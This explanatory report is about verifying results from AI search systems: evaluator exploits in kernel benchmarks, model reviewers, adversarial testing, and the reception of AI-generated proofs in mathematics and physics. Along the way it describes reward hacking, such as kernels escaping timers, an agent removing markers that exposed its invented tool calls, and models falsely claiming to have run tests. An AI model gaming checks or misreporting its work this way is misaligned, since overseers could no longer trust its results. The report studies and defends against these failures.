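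A running time can't be recalculated from the output, so the evaluator has to use its own clock and keep it running until all the work has finished. It can also check whether the measured time is physically possible on the hardware. If a processor can move at most 3,000 gigabytes per second, reading one gigabyte takes at least a third of a millisecond. A kernel that has to read a gigabyte of new data but is timed at a tenth of a millisecond must have skipped some work or escaped the timer. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab added guidance on such plausibility checks to KernelBench. These checks catch only extreme claims, since a false gain of 10% usually stays within the physical limits.

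### Held-out checks and model reviewers

A held-out check catches hacks that depend on particular cases or answers. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that one model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team immediately suspected a hack, and they soon found and fixed the main exploit.

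New test cases don't help if the held-out check has the same flaw as the evaluator. If the timer misses a kernel's work on one input, it will probably miss it on every other input. The final check therefore needs its own measurement code as well as its own data.

A language model can review code for tricks that no test covers, but it makes mistakes. Lange and colleagues built three model reviewers to look for errors in compilation, memory access and numerical results. Each was tuned on 30 kernels, and their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. The reviewers filtered kernels before the hardware tests, and the share of valid kernels among those tested rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for one type of calculation. Because the hardware tests run afterwards, they can still reject a bad kernel that a reviewer passes.

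In Vesper, the reviewer runs after the evaluator, so any hack the reviewer misses enters the store. Suppose 80 of 1,000 candidates are hacks, and the reviewer correctly classifies 80% of the hacks and 80% of the legitimate programs. It removes 64 hacks and 184 legitimate programs, which cuts the share of hacks from 8% to about 2%. But the remaining 16 are hacks that this reviewer doesn't detect. If one has the top score, the search will breed from it and may fill the store with similar ones. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often their reviewer was wrong.

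A reviewer from a different model family might have different blind spots. It also makes sense for a person to read the few highest-scoring programs and any program that causes a sudden jump in score, because those influence the search most.

*MusaCoder*'s verifier puts cheating in its own category, separate from failed compilation, crashes and wrong answers, which makes the hack rate easy to monitor. The model also receives this category as feedback during training, so it could learn to write hacks that the verifier doesn't label as cheating. A second detector whose results are never fed back to the model would help show whether this is happening.

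### Trying to break the candidate

Fixed tests can miss a weakness that a tester could find by studying the candidate. In *Let the Abyss Stare Back*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) present DASES, a system that adapts its tests to the candidate. One part proposes a candidate, and a second, the falsifier, designs new tests to break it. A third explains the failure and suggests the next change. The system accepts a candidate once its errors stay below limits the team set in advance, even on the falsifier's hardest valid tests.

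The word "valid" matters because a falsifier with no restrictions could reject anything by making the task impossible. In the main experiment, images showed shapes such as circles, squares and triangles, and the correct label depended only on the shape. The falsifier could change the background, contrast or position, but had to leave the shape recognizable.

DASES searched for a better loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors during training, with the rest of the training code fixed. In the training images, each shape usually came with a certain kind of background, so a network could do well by learning the backgrounds. The ordinary validation images had the same flaw.

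| Loss function | Ordinary validation accuracy | Accuracy before the next round of harder tests | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the standard choice | 94.2% | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| Cross-entropy with a common penalty on large weights | 94.6% | 46.3% | 36.5% |
| Final DASES candidate | 93.8% | 54.4% | 54.3% |

Ordinary validation would have favoured the second loss function, although the third did much better on the harder tests. But Li and colleagues designed the images to be misleading, and the search saw results from most of the harder tests, so those tests were no longer held out. The paper's table caption also calls the results "predicted", so some may not be measurements.

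Standard image datasets provide a fairer test. On these, the final loss function beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 13 comparisons, but by less than one percentage point in 12 of them. The experiments apparently used a single random seed. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce 13 wins, but the small margins could easily change with another seed.

This is modest evidence that adversarial tests can lead to a better candidate, but it doesn't show that they prevent evaluation hacks in general. The falsifier searched for weaknesses in image classifiers. Detecting a flaw in the timing code or a leaked answer would require a falsifier that searched for those.

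### Does each repair only expose the next flaw?

KernelBench's history gives reason for pessimism. In 2025, separate groups reported answers left over in memory, work that escaped the timer, and dozens of badly designed tasks. *Kernel Contracts* attributes Sakana's problem to the lack of a requirement that kernels also be tested on input sizes withheld from the search. It proposes writing such requirements into a formal contract, but says this doesn't eliminate reward hacking, which it describes as a structural problem.

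Repairs may also make the remaining hacks harder to notice. If the team repairs only the flaws that produce absurd scores, the remaining hacks will produce plausible ones. A reader who would question a 100-fold speedup may accept a false gain of 5%.

Fixing a flaw in the evaluator can be worthwhile even if other flaws remain. A search tends to return the high-scoring candidates that are easiest to find, and once the easy hacks no longer work, a real improvement may be easier to find than the next hack. Fixes help most when the team also reruns its stored candidates on the corrected evaluator. Otherwise, old hacks keep their scores and the search keeps generating new candidates from them.

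Exact checks are the best answer to the objection that a search will exploit its evaluator. The verifier for a factorization or a matrix multiplication scheme reads a short list of numbers and does arithmetic on them. It runs no code from the proposer, uses no timer and leaves no cases untested, so a search has very little to exploit. The main remaining weaknesses are a wrong specification and bugs in the verifier, such as those in proof kernels.

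For many goals, only part of the claim can be checked exactly. CryptOpt's equivalence checker, for instance, verifies a program's results but not its speed. A hack could make a program look faster than it is but couldn't make a wrong program pass as correct.

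## When no automatic check captures the goal

Even an exact check can pass a result that nobody wants. The equation 317 × 429 = 135,993 is true, a proof checker would confirm it, and quite possibly nobody has written it down before. But it is worthless as a discovery, because anyone could produce as many similar equations as they liked. People who ask for a mathematical discovery want something new and important.

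Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is, and a valid proof doesn't always show why. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A proof by induction establishes this by checking that each case follows from the one before. A drawing of a square made of dots, with each odd number as an L-shaped layer around the last, shows why it is true. The proof checker Lean would accept a formal version of either argument, but it can't check which one explains the result better.

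### How mathematicians received the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's September 2026 proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down illustrates this gap. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a computing cost of $6 million to $10 million. The mathematicians NPR interviewed believed the theorem mainly because the Lean code compiled, although the written proof differs from the Lean proof in places.

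They had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano said the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, had hoped a solution would bring new tools for understanding complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence. Knowing only that a flow can break down doesn't provide those tools.

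On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a letter of protest. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes the letter's central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes another complaint, that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work.

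An open problem is a proxy, like a benchmark score. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. The proxy worked well while people solved the problems, because whoever found a proof nearly always understood it and could teach it to others. If a system is rewarded only for a proof that compiles, the reward does not favor proofs that can be taught.

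The verdict on the Navier–Stokes paper may change. NPR published its interviews two weeks after the announcement, and specialists can take much longer to digest a difficult paper by a human author. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its disproof in May of a conjecture by Erdős has already inspired further work. Outsiders can test the company's claim by reading the papers that followed.

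*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen's account of an AI result in his own field, gives a more mixed picture. In 2016 he had proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games and left the stronger one open. OpenAI's proof starts where his stopped and gets past its limits with techniques that he thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably know between them. He presumes the proof is correct but needs time to digest it, and he found the accompanying record of the model's reasoning opaque. The proof itself still seems to contain something an expert can learn from.

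### Whether a result is new

The Navier–Stokes theorem was new, but it relied partly on earlier ideas. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the approach the AI used, which they call forcing. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its search used their prompts or proofs.

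A proof checker can't determine whether a result is new. A literature search can find published sources, but it can't show what private material the model has seen, so a team also needs a record of the documents, web pages and conversations available to the model while it worked on the theorem. It helps to state separately whether the theorem is new and whether the method is, because readers tend to take a claim about one as a claim about both.

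### OpenAI's response

On 21 September OpenAI announced an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and releasing results. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that OpenAI's response to the medallists' letter led to the group, but that its nine members are unpaid and, beyond ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. According to the group's site, AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they chose to form an independent group instead. The group can make recommendations to any AI company but has no power over what a company does.

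OpenAI also said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new mathematics, so the arrangement can improve how results are presented but does not affect how fast they arrive. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, which took its models an average of three hours per result.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman discusses what a reader gains from such a release. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority. He borrows the example of a line and a circle, which can meet in at most two points. A reader with a certificate can skip trying to picture a third meeting point, but trying and failing would give them a reason to believe the claim.

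Mathematicians accept most theorems on other people's word, since nobody can work through every proof they rely on. But normally somebody has worked through each proof and can answer readers' questions about it, whereas many of the new proofs have no such person.

### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory makes rigorous mathematical sense and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part but didn't publish it. According to the announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026), the model finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October.

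OpenAI had given the material to five physicists, led by David Gross. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. By then they had published the Lean code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand.

The committee described its work in a statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The hard part was deciding whether the formal theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier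 work it built on.

A commenter on Woit's blog had described how a proof of this kind could fail to achieve its goal. A construction might satisfy the general axioms for a quantum field theory and still be a "free" theory, in which particles never interact, written in a complicated form that hides this. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks that would rule this out. A team in that position has to write part of its specification after seeing the candidate, which makes it tempting to choose tests that the candidate will pass. It helps if people with no stake in the result write the tests.

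The decision to hold back the written proof was controversial. Douglas and colleagues argued that a short, fixed delay allows the material to be released with an explanation of what it does and doesn't establish, and compared this with the few days preprint servers take to screen submissions. The mathematicians' advisory group called for immediate release. Another commenter on Woit's blog objected that a preprint server doesn't publish the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper while keeping the paper secret. That objection seems right, because OpenAI's claim was already public and outsiders couldn't test it. A delay is much easier to defend if the announcement is delayed too.

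On 25 November the committee released everything it still held. It marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it knew of, and said it would not delay any further material until physicists had agreed on a policy.

Experts still disagree about how much the result matters. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. It builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s, but he expects no such help with the mass gap.

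Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, calls the announcement a publicity stunt, sees few of the new ideas the subject needs, and denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI's description of a companion result as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", because the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. Readers can check the Higgs field objection now that the manuscript is public. But the number and worth of the proof's new ideas are matters of judgment, so a third proof checker wouldn't narrow the disagreement between Woit and Witten.

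### Research that people have to judge

In most research outside mathematics, even the correctness of the main claim depends on judgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on a research question. The questions' original authors rejected both results. A loop that kept every project whose code ran and experiments finished would probably have accepted them. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own, but they also know best what a good answer to their question needs.

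Yang and colleagues suggest why engineering skill doesn't carry over. Most systems search within a frame set by people, who supply the question, the variables and the evaluator. When research stalls, the frame is often at fault, and searching within it more efficiently won't fix the problem. For example, two explanations may fit every observation because the instrument can't tell them apart, in which case a better measurement would help more than new hypotheses. Or an improvement may vanish on a different split of the data because the evaluator was measuring the wrong thing.

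A useful outcome can also look like a failure. Yang and colleagues count it as progress to show that an effect doesn't replicate, or that current measurements can't answer a question. An acceptance rule that keeps only results that raise the score rejects both kinds of finding.

### Language models as reviewers

Because experts have little time, researchers sometimes have a language model judge the research instead. Studies of such reviewers often report how frequently the model agrees with people, but agreement can be high even when a reviewer ignores the content of the papers. If a panel accepts 25 of 100 papers, for example, a program that rejects every paper agrees with the panel 75% of the time.

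Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p − q)/(1 − q).

The program that rejects everything has p = q = 0.75, so its kappa is 0. Suppose a model also accepts 25 papers, including 15 that the panel accepted. It agrees with the panel on those 15 and on 65 rejections, so p is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, which makes kappa about 0.47. Raw agreement is only five points higher than the program's, but the model's kappa is much higher because its decisions match the panel's more often than chance would predict.

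Even a good kappa should be compared with a human baseline, because a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. When maintainers re-reviewed patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. A model that matched the human baseline still wouldn't necessarily be as good as a human reviewer. If the model and the panel both favour confident writing, they will agree often and be wrong about the same papers.

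Models are more useful for finding specific errors, because a person can check each one. On the day of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). No human referee could have read the draft that fast. But a model's failure to find errors is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Formalization exposed gaps in the algebra paper that several AI reviews had missed.

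It would be reasonable to let a model's objections delay a candidate until somebody has answered them, but not to accept one on the model's approval alone. Approval is also the riskier signal to optimize, because a search that keeps whatever a model reviewer likes will favor work that appeals to that reviewer, and persuasive writing may be easier to produce than good research.

### Alignment research as a hard case

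Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Those untested situations make the research very hard to score, because the most important failures may be rare, appear only in future models, or occur only when a model has no sign that anyone is watching.

One way to get a score is to choose particular failures in advance and measure how often they still happen after a proposed fix. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated researchers that worked on ten target failures. A fixed list also allows a comparison with human researchers on the same targets. But a fix can score well for the wrong reason, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed its invented tool calls.

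Suppose a model sometimes claims to have run tests when it hasn't, and a proposed fix cuts the rate of false claims from 20% to zero on 500 test prompts. The model would get the same score whether it had become more honest, stopped mentioning tests, or learned to recognize prompts of that style.

Even if the model has improved, 500 results without a false claim show only that the true rate of false claims is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow about 6,000 false claims in a million uses. The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

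A team can learn more by freezing the fix and then asking people who haven't seen it to write new prompts. The prompts should also test for related failures that weren't on the list, such as claiming to have read a file that the model never opened. If the fix made the model more honest, those failures should become rarer too. The team also has to check that the model is still useful, since a model could avoid false claims by refusing every task.

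Comparing automated researchers with human researchers doesn't solve the problem if both are judged by the same measure. The comparison can show that the automated researchers reduce the measured failures faster or with fewer resources, but not whose fixes would work elsewhere. Human researchers may choose a lower-scoring fix because they understand why it works. The comparison also requires giving both sides similar time, computing power and access to the evaluator.

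### A third verdict

When evidence is incomplete, a rule that allows only "pass" and "fail" forces a wrong answer. *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system with a third verdict, "unresolved". Each check returns 1, 0 or ⊥, where ⊥ means the evidence is inconclusive. Only a 1 lets a candidate into the accepted store, but the system doesn't treat unresolved candidates as refuted. If a server crashes, for instance, the system tries again and doesn't count the crash against the idea being tested.

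Before the search, a contract fixes the data, the evaluators, the budget, what the system may edit, and how broad a claim it may make. Every proposal comes with a hypothesis, a predicted effect, and a test that could prove it wrong. An append-only log records each attempt, including its score and the reason for any rejection.

EPOCH's limit on claims is its most useful part for results that people will later have to judge. If a program has checked a formula for every n up to 1,000, EPOCH allows only the claim that the formula holds up to 1,000. One of its results is a procedure that finds the median of 23 numbers with 54 comparisons, which shows only that no more than 54 are needed.

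The Yang–Mills material shows how this would work on a result with several parts.

| Claim | Evidence by 25 November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The formal theorem is true | Lean checked the proof | Supported |
| The theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory | It passed the committee's stronger tests | Supported, on the committee's judgment |
| The written proof is correct | The committee doesn't claim to understand it fully | Unresolved |
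| OpenAI's material credits earlier work properly | The committee found that it doesn't | Refuted |
| The theory has a mass gap | None, and OpenAI didn't claim it | Outside the claim |

A headline that said OpenAI's proof had "passed" would hide three of these five rows.

After the search, EPOCH freezes the selected candidate and reruns the checks outside the loop, without returning the results to the search. One can also write a separate implementation of the check from its definition.

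Guo and colleagues report that EPOCH scored 0.65 on 12 algorithm-design tasks, compared with 0.53 for the best of four other systems on the same budget. On seven tasks with new test inputs, its average lead over that system was 0.04, and on one task EPOCH fell behind the other systems by 0.27. On 14 mathematical problems, it scored 0.57, about the same as OpenEvolve's 0.56.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score over six tasks fell from 77 to 40 without the admission checks and to 36 without the attempts to refute candidates. But the scale gives the best version on each task 100 and the worst 0, even if their original scores were 0.91 and 0.90.

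The main reason to keep such records is to prevent false acceptances, but these experiments measure how good the accepted candidates are. Testing whether the records prevent false acceptances would require an audit of what the system accepted with and without them. For now, the argument for a third verdict is based on common sense, which is probably enough, since writing "unresolved" in a log takes very little effort.

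### Replication

Rerunning a frozen candidate shows that the recorded result wasn't an accident of one run, but it doesn't test the choices that went into the experiment. To test those, a second team has to start from the written claim, collect its own data and write its own code. If the second team gets a different answer, either team may have made a mistake, or the claim may have left out a condition. Finding the cause is often the most informative part of the replication.

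Full replication takes about as much effort as the original work, so a team can't demand it for every candidate. It makes most sense for results that later work will build on. A less demanding option is to give a separate group of agents the claim and the method, but not the result, and compare their findings with the original. Agents based on the same model may share the same misconceptions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

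### How much people can review

All these options require human reading time, which is scarce. If an expert needed five hours to form an opinion of each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which is optimistic, reading them all would take 3,610 hours, or about two working years for one person. In practice it would take many people, because no mathematician is an expert in all the fields the manuscripts cover.

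Checking a random sample would take far less time. Reading 60 manuscripts would take 300 hours, and if all 60 were sound, the readers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole set were wrong. They still wouldn't know which ones, so anyone who wanted to use a manuscript outside the sample would know only that it was probably sound.

Software teams face the same problem every day. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) estimated that pull requests increased by a factor of 2.09. If review hours stay the same, a team that used to read every request can now read 48% of them, or spend 48% as long on each.

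Reviewers can estimate the error rate from a random sample, and the precision of that estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total. But the number of errors that nobody reads still grows with the total. If 5% of 1,000 changes are bad, careful reviewers who read a random 60 will catch three bad changes on average and miss 47. With 2,090 changes and the same error rate, they will still catch about three but miss about 100.

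A team should therefore use the sample to decide whether to trust the check, and set in advance how many bad changes it will tolerate. For example, if more than two of the 60 are bad, the loop stops accepting work until someone finds the cause. The rest of the reviewing time should go to the changes where an error would do the most damage, whether or not the sample includes them.

The other remedy is to generate proposals only as fast as reviewers can assess them. The Yang–Mills committee took 15 days after the announcement to satisfy itself about one submission, and has since said that it can't promise to review every new one. Generating more proposals than people can assess doesn't increase the number that get assessed, and the backlog makes it harder to find the results that deserve attention.

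Authors can also make each review shorter, as Anthropic did by releasing compact versions of the Riemann proof. A team could go further and ask for a page that states the main idea, identifies the new steps, and cites the earlier papers that the rest comes from. Gómez-Serrano's complaints about the Navier–Stokes paper would serve as a checklist. An author who can't produce such a page has probably not finished the work. A person would still have to judge the page, but reading it takes only minutes.
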